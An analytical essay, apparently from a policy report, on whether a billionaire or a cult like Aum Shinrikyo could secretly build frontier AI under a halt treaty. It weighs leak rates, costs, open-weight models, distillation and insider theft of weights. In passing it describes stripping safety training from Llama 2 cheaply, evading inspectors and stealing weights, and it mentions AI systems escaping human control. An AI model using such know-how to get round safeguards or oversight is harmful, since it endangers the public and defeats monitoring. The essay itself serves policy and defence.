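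| Yearly chance per person | 20 people, one year | 200 people, one year | 20 people, three years | 200 people, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.025% | 0.5% | 5% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | 45% | 99.8% |

Grimes's own formula gives almost the same answers at his low rates. It understates the chance of exposure for large or leaky groups, because the part in square brackets can never exceed 1. Under his formula, even a million careless conspirators would have only a 63 percent chance of exposure in their first year.

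His rates are low partly because he chose assumptions that favored the conspirators. For PRISM he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, though far fewer people would have known about the program. For the FBI he counted about 500 forensic staff, but only 28 analysts specialized in the hair comparisons at the center of the scandal. Using 28 instead gives a yearly chance of about 0.4 percent per person. At that rate, the chance of exposure over three years would be 23 percent for a team of 20 and 93 percent for a team of 200. The 1 percent in the illustration is therefore high but not absurd.

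In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) criticizes the whole approach. He points out that nobody can count the secrets that have never come out, so a sample of exposed ones may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes accepts that this is possible but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. Hagen also argues that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, and that leaks often achieve nothing because people don't believe them.

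The point about temporary secrecy matters most for AI, because a project that stayed hidden until it had trained a superintelligence would have succeeded even if a member confessed the next day. Disbelief would protect a project less under a halt agreement, because inspectors could visit a suspected data center and governments might reward the person who reported it. Members may also not decide independently whether to leak. Wu and Ba left xAI within a day of each other, and people who share a grievance might leak together too. For a given average rate of leaking, such clustering would make exposure somewhat less likely than the formula implies.

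None of this gives a reliable percentage for a real AI project. But Grimes is probably right that when secrets last, it is mainly because few people know them. A private builder under a ban would have a strong reason to keep the team as small as possible.

### Could AI systems replace the staff?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a small team may be able to do what once took hundreds of people. Discovery Loop says its output per person is at least ten times that of others in similar settings, according to 凤凰网's *80亿！前谷歌首席科学家拿新融资，Hinton、李飞飞都押注了* (2026). If so, its 43 staff could do the work of 430 people, nearly as many as OpenAI credited for GPT-5. But output is hard to compare between research teams, and running more experiments doesn't always produce a better model.

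Epoch AI tested how well AI systems could do its own employees' jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026 the two best models averaged 65 percent. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. In research work, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

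Epoch AI's tasks didn't include training a frontier model, so these results can't show how many engineers a project could do without. They suggest that research judgment is still difficult to automate. A few experts could use AI systems to do far more, because they would notice the systems' mistakes. A devoted group with no experts would gain less, since it might not know which parts of the work to trust.

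Anyone with a credit card can currently hire this kind of help. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats 500,000 tokens as roughly one researcher's daily output, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. That output would cost $20 a day at Anthropic's price. The equivalent of a thousand researchers working every day for a year would cost about $7 million, plus the charge for what the model reads.

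The leading companies could run far more of these AI workers than any customer could. By the same method, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. This estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's systems. Epoch AI's results suggest that such systems don't exist yet. If they are developed while AI development is still legal, a private builder will probably fall further behind the companies with the most chips.

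Under a ban, AI companies could block requests for help with forbidden research, and Scher proposes automatic checks for such requests on all monitored chips. A hidden project would have to run an open-weight model on its own hardware. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model is about as good at cybersecurity as the top closed models were six or seven months earlier. The gap may be different for AI research, but it would have to be much larger to offer lasting protection. The project would be limited more by having to divide its few chips between running these models and training a new one.

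The timing of a ban could therefore matter a lot. Scher notes that most AI research currently requires both human experts and computing power, but will require only computing power once AI systems are good enough at it. If open-weight models reached that level before governments agreed to a ban, a hidden project would no longer need to recruit scarce experts, and very few people would be able to expose it.

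## How much does Aum Shinrikyo's failure tell us about AI?

Whether a group like Aum Shinrikyo would also fail at AI depends on how much building a model resembles making a weapon. Training a model is easier than making sarin or anthrax in some ways and much harder in others, and a ban would change several of these comparisons.

### Making a weapon and making a model

Much of the knowledge behind AI is public. Researchers have published the main methods, programmers share working training code, and anyone with a good home computer can practise on a small model cheaply and without physical danger. Endo, who ran Aum's biological program, had no such way to learn. He did have scientific papers. Bleek notes that a 1989 paper described the kind of genetic work Endo was supposedly doing, but thinks the group almost certainly couldn't have carried it out.

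Some of the skill in AI is tacit too, especially keeping a very large training run working, and the leading companies publish little about it. As with Aum's chemistry, a trained person can learn to do AI on a small scale from published work, but a large project needs people who have run one before. So AI is easier to learn than bacteriology was for Aum, and probably no easier than making sarin was.

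Progress is far easier to measure in AI. While a language model trains, the computer keeps calculating its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. The average over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*).

A model that always gives the right token a one in four chance has a loss of about 1.39. If it improves to one in two, the loss falls to 0.69. Engineers can track the loss hour by hour, check it on text the model has never seen, and forecast it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4.

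Aum had nothing comparable to the training loss, which shows developers whether a model is improving, and its leaders never found out why their anthrax hurt nobody. But Aum also ignored test results it did have. It tested its botulinum liquid on mice, which showed no ill effects, and sprayed it from trucks anyway, according to Bleek. Bluffing about a model would be harder, because any colleague could ask it a question and read the answer. A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model will obey its owner or have a particular dangerous skill, so a group could watch the loss fall for months and still not get what it wanted. Even so, quick feedback makes AI a good deal easier to develop than the biological weapons Aum attempted.

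Hiring and buying are also easier for an AI project, as long as its work is legal. It can advertise for the experts it needs, which Aum couldn't do. If a halt agreement banned the work, a hidden project would probably find hiring about as hard as Aum did, and buying harder. Aum could buy ordinary chemicals through its own companies, but a large order of chips would itself be suspicious under such an agreement.

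A finished model is also easier to keep than a poison. Sarin decays, an attack uses it up, and Aum destroyed about twenty liters of it for fear of a raid. A group could copy a trained model's weights to a few portable drives, or send a terabyte of them elsewhere in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Engineers also save the weights at intervals during training, so a group that had to move could resume from the last copy if it found more chips. Until the model was finished, though, the group would have to hide several thousand chips, which is much harder than hiding twenty liters of liquid.

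Cost is a much bigger obstacle to building frontier AI than it was to Aum's chemical weapons program. Aum's failed sarin factory cost about $65 million in today's money, and the research computing for a model at today's frontier would cost roughly 200 to 460 times as much. No known fringe group could pay that, although some could afford the roughly $22 million it might take to break the draft treaty's limit.

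Partial success is also less useful in AI than in chemical weapons. Aum's sarin was impure and badly spread, but it still killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway. A group that trained a second-rate model would have nothing better than what anyone could already download for free. If AI becomes dangerous only above some level of capability, a group that gets nine tenths of the way there may gain little added ability to cause harm.

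This disadvantage would shrink under a ban. Once frontier AI stopped advancing, even a modest improvement on the best open-weight model would give a group something nobody else had, and the group could keep working toward the same target after each failure.

### What other violent groups have built

Other violent groups have also attempted difficult engineering. In 2016 START, a terrorism research center led by the University of Maryland, published case studies that included Aum and several groups that were more successful.

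The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army that trafficked cocaine, began with disposable speedboats. As patrols got better at finding them, it moved over two decades to reusable vessels that travel fully underwater with more than 10 tons of cargo (Jacome 2016). One of these vessels can cost more than $10 million, according to *Narcosubmarines*, an article from the maritime security think tank CIMSEC. START's *New study examines FARC's development of narco-submarines* attributes this progress to the group's money, people, influence and safe havens, along with a "culture of learning".

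Los Zetas, a Mexican drug cartel, built an encrypted radio network that grew to reach from Texas to Guatemala. *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development* (Halverson, 2016) reports that it lasted six years despite the government and rival cartels. A technology consultant told the Associated Press that the system appeared cheap and easy to extend. An interviewee in VICE's *Los Zetas Drug Cartel Have Their Own Radio Network* says the cartel kidnapped engineers, forced them to work and then disposed of them. Captors can tell at once whether a radio works, but they would have much more trouble supervising AI research, because they would have to rely on their prisoners' judgment about which experiments to run.

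Abdul Qadeer Khan, widely seen as the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, ran a black market in nuclear technology through the 1980s and 1990s. He supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya with the help of middlemen and businesses in more than 20 countries. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* (MacCalman, 2016) concludes that a non-state actor could obtain and sell a complete nuclear weapons program. But Khan didn't develop one from nothing. *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, FAS's summary of a thesis, traces his business back to the network that Pakistan's government had used to buy parts for its own program. The closest equivalent in AI would be an insider who sold a company's model weights.

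A group's engineering can be judged too early, as the tunnels that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, dug into Israel show. By August 2014 the Israeli army claimed to have found and destroyed more than 30 of them, according to Watkins and James (2016). The two researchers judged the tunnels a success as engineering but only a limited one as an offensive weapon, according to START's *Intern team authors peer-reviewed journal article on Hamas*. Morag (2025), in *Subterranean Warfare's Strategic Coming of Age*, argues that tunnels became strategically important in the war that began in October 2023, because Hamas kept virtually all its main assets underground.

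None of these groups had to advance science. Submarines, encrypted radios, tunnels and nuclear equipment already existed, and the groups copied, adapted or resold them. Their early efforts were also useful, since even a crude boat could deliver cocaine. Their success is better evidence that a private group could reproduce an older AI model than that it could reach the frontier.

### Would an AI project meet Ackerman's conditions?

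Gary Ackerman (2016), who later wrote *Existential Terrorism* with Kallenborn, compared the cases and found that at least some violent groups can achieve "genuinely impressive feats of engineering" while hiding from security forces, though many obstacles remain. Rivinius (2016), in *Designing Danger*, lists five characteristics that he thinks may make a group more likely to attempt such work and succeed. The table applies them to Aum and to two kinds of private builder.

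| Characteristic | Aum | Billionaire working openly | Fringe group under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes taking risks | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Commits large resources for a long time | Had the money, but kept changing projects | Yes, while money and interest last | Enough to break the treaty, far too little for the frontier |
| Has a specialized research unit in a fairly safe place | Partly, but fear of raids interrupted the work | Yes | Only if it can hide the chips and their power supply |
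| Perseveres after setbacks | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |
| Has the expertise or can easily get it | In laboratory chemistry, but not in bacteriology | Yes, at a high price | Rarely |

The billionaire has more resources, a safer place to work and easier access to experts, but the fringe group may be more willing to take risks and persevere. A rich person with other interests can stop, and SpaceX found it more profitable to rent its chips to a competitor than to leave them unused. A fringe group might keep going for years, but it would still need to get chips and experts.

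A safe place may be the hardest thing for a private builder to find under a ban. FARC had the jungle, Hamas governed territory, and Los Zetas operated freely across large parts of Mexico. A private builder has nothing similar unless a government shelters it, and then the treaty's members would be dealing with that government as well.

Ackerman presents these ideas as hypotheses that need further research. They fit Aum well, since its laboratory chemistry worked and its biology, where it lacked expertise, failed. But Aum was one of the cases he drew on, so it isn't an independent test of them.

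Rivinius also suggests that groups are most likely to try to develop their own technology when their circumstances change in a way that their existing technology can't handle, and they can't get what they need from anyone else. He reports that this was arguably an important reason for FARC, Los Zetas and the Provisional IRA, an Irish paramilitary group. Today, almost any group can rent a better AI system than it could build, so it has little reason to start its own project. A ban that took the best systems off the market could give some groups a reason, though a weaker one if they already had a good open-weight model on their own computers.

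### Reassurance and alarm

The reassuring interpretation of Aum is that money and devotion can't make up for a lack of skill, and that devotion makes bad judgment worse. Danzig and colleagues say the group's hierarchy made its weapons programs easier to start and fund but distorted their development, and they expect similar effects in other terrorist organizations (summary reproduced in Wittes 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*).

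If so, it may be misleading to imagine a group like Aum that avoids its mistakes. A member independent enough to tell Asahara that his anthrax was harmless might also have objected to his plans to bring about the end of the world. A leader like him could damage an AI project in the same way, by insisting on a bad design for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

FARC complicates this argument because it was also an ideological organization with a strict chain of command, yet it spent two decades learning from its boats. It may have done so because it needed the boats to deliver cocaine, and a lost cargo is hard to explain away. Zeal may do the most harm when a group's leaders can ignore their failures.

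Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011) is more alarming. Its author, Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, believes that only luck and Aum's strange internal dynamics made it miss several chances to do far more damage. He writes that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart". Aum kept trying for five years and killed more people with sarin than with anything it had tried before. A group with the same resources and a more sensible leader might have gone further. Danzig and colleagues likewise warn that early failures may be a sign of later success if a group persists.

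Both sides can cite the fact that police rarely interfered with Aum. It means that Aum failed mostly because of its own mistakes, and that a more competent group would have met little resistance. But it also means that Aum failed under unusually easy conditions. A hidden AI project would have to avoid inspectors from the start, and Aum lost months of work merely because it feared a raid.

The reassuring interpretation is more convincing for a fringe group trying to reach the frontier, which would need better judgment than Aum's and far more money. The alarming one becomes more convincing if costs fall or the group can start from a model someone else trained. Neither helps much in predicting what a billionaire could do. Musk's xAI and Liang's DeepSeek are closer comparisons, and they reached or came near the frontier by hiring capable researchers.

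### The limits of one case

The *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to the literature on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, notes that both those who dismiss the threat and those who fear it cite Aum to support their view. Bleek recommends caution about generalizing from a single case, especially one this odd.

A simple calculation shows how little one failure can establish. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that groups like Aum succeed 10 percent of the time and that they succeed 50 percent of the time. A failure has a 90 percent chance of happening if the lower rate is right and a 50 percent chance if the higher rate is right. After seeing one failure, the person's confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50 percent to

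0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64 percent.

That change is real but small. Aum failed at several projects, but they aren't independent tests because the same small group ran nearly all of them.

Aum also failed partly because biological weapons are hard for anyone to make. The Soviet Union worked on them for about sixty years and spent an estimated $35 billion, yet its work on engineered pathogens apparently never got beyond an exploratory stage. If a superpower found this so hard, Aum's failure tells us little about what a cult could achieve in another field. By contrast, several companies have trained strong AI models with fewer than 200 credited people.

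The evidence is also selective. Most of what is known about Aum comes from police investigations and from members who talked after their arrest. Evidence of this kind may leave out groups that gave up early, which would make such projects look more promising than they are. It also leaves out any group that is still hiding, which would make such projects look less competent than they are.

The 2016 case studies have a similar problem. START explains that the Hamas study's researchers listed possible groups, then narrowed the list based on the available literature and potential interest. That favors famous projects, and nobody has counted failures such as smugglers' submarines that sank on their first trip.

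Governments can generalize too much from one memorable case. After Aum's 1995 attack, American security agencies came to expect that future terrorism would be chemical, religious and apocalyptic. Researchers still debate whether this expectation led the agencies to underestimate more conventional attacks before September 2001.

### Aum as a user of AI

Aum also comes up in discussions of how people might misuse AI. In his talk *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence to design a deadly virus and help release it. He assumes that somebody else has already built the system. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he points out that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if it served a group like Aum. He thinks the main question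 is how much power the system gives to its user, or to itself.

A cult that uses a finished AI system doesn't need the chips, staff and months of training required to build one, so Aum's failure is much less reassuring about cults that use AI than about cults that try to build it. Aum lacked expert advice on bacteria, which a sufficiently capable AI could provide from outside the cult's hierarchy. Nielsen fears that superintelligence may "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

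He overstates what Aum achieved. He calls its chemical and biological efforts "especially successful", although its biological weapons have no known human victims. He also quotes a historian's claim that police raids found enough sarin to kill over four million people. This is hard to reconcile with Danzig and colleagues' account, in which Aum destroyed its stock in January 1995 and hurriedly made a small, impure batch for the subway attack. But his argument requires only a group that wanted mass destruction and lacked the skill to achieve it, and Aum was clearly such a group.

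Good advice wouldn't have solved all of Aum's problems. Someone still had to weld the pipes in its sarin factory and replace a pump. According to Global Security Newswire, a member told Danzig's team that the pump "spouted like a whale". Asahara's senior followers ignored warnings from their best chemist and might have ignored an AI's warnings too. Science also depends on observations that can take a long time, as Nielsen accepts. He expects a superintelligence to remove many of these delays, but he doesn't think any system could remove them all.

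The two dangers also call for different precautions. Governments can try to stop a builder before the model exists by tracking chips, power use and staff. To stop a user, they would have to rely on safeguards in the AI system and on controls over the materials and equipment an attacker needs. Nielsen mentions screening viral sequences and controlling equipment for biological synthesis. A halt agreement could keep both dangers from growing by preventing anyone from training a more powerful system, but it wouldn't stop a cult from using existing models.

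## Are there cheaper ways to a dangerous system than training one at the frontier?

A private builder who wants to do more than use existing AI systems could save a lot of money by waiting until today's capabilities become cheap to copy, improving a model that someone else has released, or stealing one.

### Waiting for the price to fall

Developers need less computing every year to reach a given level of capability, because they find better algorithms and prepare better training data. Chips also improve. If the computing needed falls by a factor *a* each year, and each dollar buys *h* times as much of it, then a run that costs *C* today will cost, after *t* years,

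*C* ÷ (*a* × *h*)^*t*.

The most common estimate of *a* is about 3. If chips did not improve, a $500 million run, roughly the price of Grok 4's, would cost $500 million ÷ 3^4, or about $6 million, after four years. If chips also kept improving by 49 percent a year, it would cost about $1.3 million.

Training costs sometimes fall faster than this. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released only about five months earlier, took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

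*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, that put the yearly factor between about 3 and 4. Other estimates vary more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 once post-training is included, with a likely range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that drafted the halt agreement, looks at the models that reached each benchmark score with the least training. It gets 16 with one way of averaging the results and 60 with another. Its author expects about 20 for the following year, with a likely range of 2 to 200.

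| Source | Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost of a $500 million run after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | $13 million |
| Common estimate | 3 times | $6 million |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | $50,000 |
| MIRI | 20 times | $3,000 |

The last two rows are hard to believe. Epoch AI itself notes that a tenfold yearly gain implies a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. Few companies disclose how much computing they use, and developers can train a small model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. Some of the savings come from training on text from better models, so they depend on someone else having paid to train those models.

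The example also covers only the final training run. Research computing for a model like Grok 4 might cost $5 billion. If that cost fell threefold each year, it would take about three and a half years to reach $100 million. While AI development stays legal, the leading developers would move further ahead in that time.

Waiting would be more useful to someone hiding from inspectors, who would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the computing power needed for a job falls threefold each year, a job that needs 10,000 H100s would need about 1,000 two years later.

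### Would prices keep falling after a halt?

A halt agreement that stopped chip makers from improving their products would immediately remove one source of savings. Its effect on algorithmic progress is less clear, because researchers disagree about how much computing power is needed to improve algorithms.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Eight H100s' worth of hardware was enough for about half of them, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that much. He concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

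His totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that an idea succeeds in a large model. The requirements are also growing, and on current trends the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully, so the figures don't show the minimum computing each discovery needed.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to think a halt would work. Earlier research had found that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed modern features from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Together, the features they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

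Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that save more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for how much data to use with a model of a given size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that without large runs, algorithms might have improved only about twentyfold in a decade, less than chips did.

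The Transformer appears in both studies and helps reconcile them. By Barnett's figures, its inventors used a machine with less than a tenth of the power of one H100. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in small experiments, and they calculate that it was about 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017 and about 350 times at the scale of 2023. Someone with very little hardware can therefore have a valuable idea, but may not be able to benefit from it or even tell that it is valuable.

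The 2023 scale in that calculation is about 10^22 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the draft treaty forbids new training, so a hidden builder could still use the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The treaty would mainly hold back future discoveries that help only in larger runs.

Their result calls for caution for two reasons. Epoch AI objects that the experiments were so small that the estimates for large models extrapolate the measured trend about 100,000-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If a treaty kept runs small, they might look for methods that work better at that size.

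Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's study to estimate what would have happened if training runs had never grown beyond 10^18 operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. At that slower rate, repeating a $500 million run would still cost about $39 million after four years. Even that rate may be too high for future progress, since most of the gain came from the Transformer, and there may not be another invention like it. Forethought concludes that a cap on training would work better than the treaty's drafters assumed, and that the case for restricting research is weaker.

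The restrictions on research would further slow the fall in training costs if people obeyed them. If progress dropped to a tenth of its old pace, in line with the upper end of Scher's guess about how much research would continue, the same run would still cost about $320 million after four years. AI systems that do research could make costs fall faster. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, such systems keep speeding up progress with no additional chips or people, though he warns that this figure is not a probability.

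Prices would therefore probably fall much more slowly after an effective halt than before it, so each year the halt is delayed would give a hidden builder a cheaper starting point. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, warns that within a few years the resources needed to build a superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and that terrorists might eventually be able to obtain them. He gives no figures, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would cost.

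### Starting from an open-weight model

A builder can avoid paying for pre-training by downloading an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

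Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap in cyberattack skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, so the leading companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

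The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce safeguards on copies that other people run, and removing the safeguards is cheap. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

Further training can also make a model more capable. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn the base model behind DeepSeek-V3 into R1, which scored about 80 percent on a difficult American mathematics contest. The earlier chat model made from the same base had scored 39 percent. DeepSeek put the computing cost of this step at about $294,000, excluding staff and earlier research, so a group with $100 million could afford the computing for more than 300 such runs. If the chips ran at a quarter of an H100's top speed, they performed about 10^23 operations, the level at which the draft treaty would forbid further training of an existing model.

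A builder can also train a model on answers written by a better one, which is often called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at small models trained on R1's answers. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a small model with 32 billion weights scored 62 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad ability several times over, but probably not tenfold.

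The savings can be much larger for a single narrow skill. This is worrying, because a group that wants to cause harm may not need a model that is good at everything.

Distillation mainly helps a builder catch up with the teacher model. To go well beyond it, the builder would need new ideas, large experiments and extensive reinforcement learning, as the leading companies do. Companies can also keep their best models private or refuse to serve suspicious customers, and they have a reason to. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA have accused Chinese AI companies of using distillation on American models.

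An open-weight model gives a builder most of the capability of today's public systems almost for free, but going beyond that is still expensive. If the best current systems cannot yet escape human control, a few hundred thousand dollars of extra training is unlikely to turn a slightly weaker one into a superintelligence. That training could more easily produce a system that helps its owner attack people.

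### Stealing a model

Theft is the only one of these shortcuts that could immediately give a builder the best model in the world, possibly one that the public can't use. Miotti recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it was so good at cyberattacks. A thief who had a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them, and the company wouldn't be monitoring their use.

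The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has published a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs and other non-state groups, but not skilled government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. The Financial Times report relies on two unnamed people, so the ratings are less certain than those in a published audit would be.

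If the ratings are right, a cult's hackers would probably fail, though "just below" leaves some doubt. But a group can now use its own computers to run open-weight models with considerable hacking skill, so defences that were good enough against criminals in 2024 may no longer be.

A group would have a better chance of stealing a model's weights with an insider's help. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights, aimed mainly at attackers without state backing. The company limited how fast data could leave its systems. At one megabit a second, for example, copying a terabyte of weights would take about three months, rather than about two hours on a fast connection. But Anthropic did not promise that its security standard would stop sophisticated insiders who already had access to systems that handle the weights.

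The chance of finding an accomplice depends on how popular the group is among the people with access to the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people at a company have access. At the same hypothetical rates used for recruiting researchers, the chance that at least one of them would help is about 18 percent for a cult (one sympathizer in a thousand) and about 98 percent for a popular movement (one in fifty). The group would still have to find that person without alerting the others, and one person may not be able to copy the weights without help.

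Companies' own staff are already a security concern. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. Trying to record conversations is very different from stealing a model, but both depend on access that outsiders lack.

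Stolen weights don't come with the people, data and experience that produced them, so a thief would find it hard to build a better model. The stolen model would soon be out of date if development continued elsewhere, but it would keep its value after a halt. The draft treaty would let companies keep serving existing models, so the weights would remain on their computers for years, and some of the staff might be angry about losing their research.

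### A billionaire and a cult with $100 million

The two builders in the table differ most in how long they would have to wait. The table assumes that the billionaire can raise $5 billion in cash, enough to pay for the research computing behind a model like Grok 4, and that the cult can spend everything it has.

| Shortcut | Billionaire | Cult with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to match Grok 4 | No need to wait | About 3.5 years at a threefold yearly fall, or 6 years at Forethought's slower rate |
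| Improving an open-weight model | Easily affordable, with skilled staff available while the work is legal | Affordable, but short of experts |
| Stealing weights | Could pay an insider well, but has a fortune and freedom to lose | Needs a sympathizer with access, and its members may accept the risk of prison |

A billionaire who can work openly has little reason to steal anything, because they could spend the same money on a share in an AI company or on hiring some of its researchers. Starting from an open-weight model would save time, but a billionaire who wanted to lead the field would still have to pay most of the cost of a frontier project.

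For the cult, an open-weight model is clearly the best choice, both now and under a ban. It is already available, and the group could keep trying to improve it after each failure. Waiting would save the cult money but leave it with the same shortage of skilled people. Theft could give it a far better system, but success would depend mostly on luck.

### Would defenders have something better?

One objection to worrying about these shortcuts is that they mostly lead to models that are behind the frontier. If a cult has a model that is three months old, governments and companies have newer ones, many more chips to run them on, and far more people. They can find and fix weaknesses in software before the cult's model finds them.

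This is a strong argument in some areas, but a better model doesn't help until somebody acts on its advice. In a test listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied repairs that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, who were still exposed. It turned the repairs into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare. An engineered disease would be harder still to counter, because even an excellent vaccine design must be tested and manufactured.

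A halt would also weaken the objection because the defenders' models would stop improving. A hidden builder who started 93 days behind and progressed at a tenth of the pre-ban pace would catch up with the best public models in about two and a half years, and then overtake any defender who obeyed the treaty. If the real gap is a year because companies have better models they haven't released, catching up would take ten years.

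Defenders could use that time to repair software, stockpile medical supplies and look for the builder, while keeping their advantage in chips. Those preparations could be enough to survive a slightly better model in the wrong hands. They would help much less against a superintelligence, so the treaty would still depend on finding the builder before one was built.

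## Would a private project be noticed, and could it be stopped?

A billionaire who set out to train a frontier model today would be easy to notice but hard to stop. A data center big enough for the job shows up in satellite images, building permits and company documents, but a builder who didn't sell or release anything could probably stay within the law. Under a halt agreement, governments would have the power to stop such a project, but they would have to find it first.

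### What the law requires now

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The legislators were mainly thinking of companies with customers.

California's SB 53 (2025) covers any person who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. On the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, a run of that size would cost about $220 million, a hundred times as much as the smallest run that would break the draft treaty. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally.

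A builder with no revenue has far fewer duties. They must publish a short report on a new model, but only when they let other people use it. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. If they broke these rules, they would not face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report dangers and lets those employees sue, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and a reckless builder might not hire any.

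The revenue test counts affiliates under common control, so a billionaire who runs a large company couldn't avoid the heavier duties by setting up a separate laboratory with no income. But a billionaire whose fortune is in cash and minority shareholdings might never meet the test.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version the following March. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's law and applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Its definition of a person includes any "group of persons acting in concert", so a movement or sect with no legal form would count. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident.

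New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop a frontier model in the state. Under Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for anyone who can pay for a frontier project.

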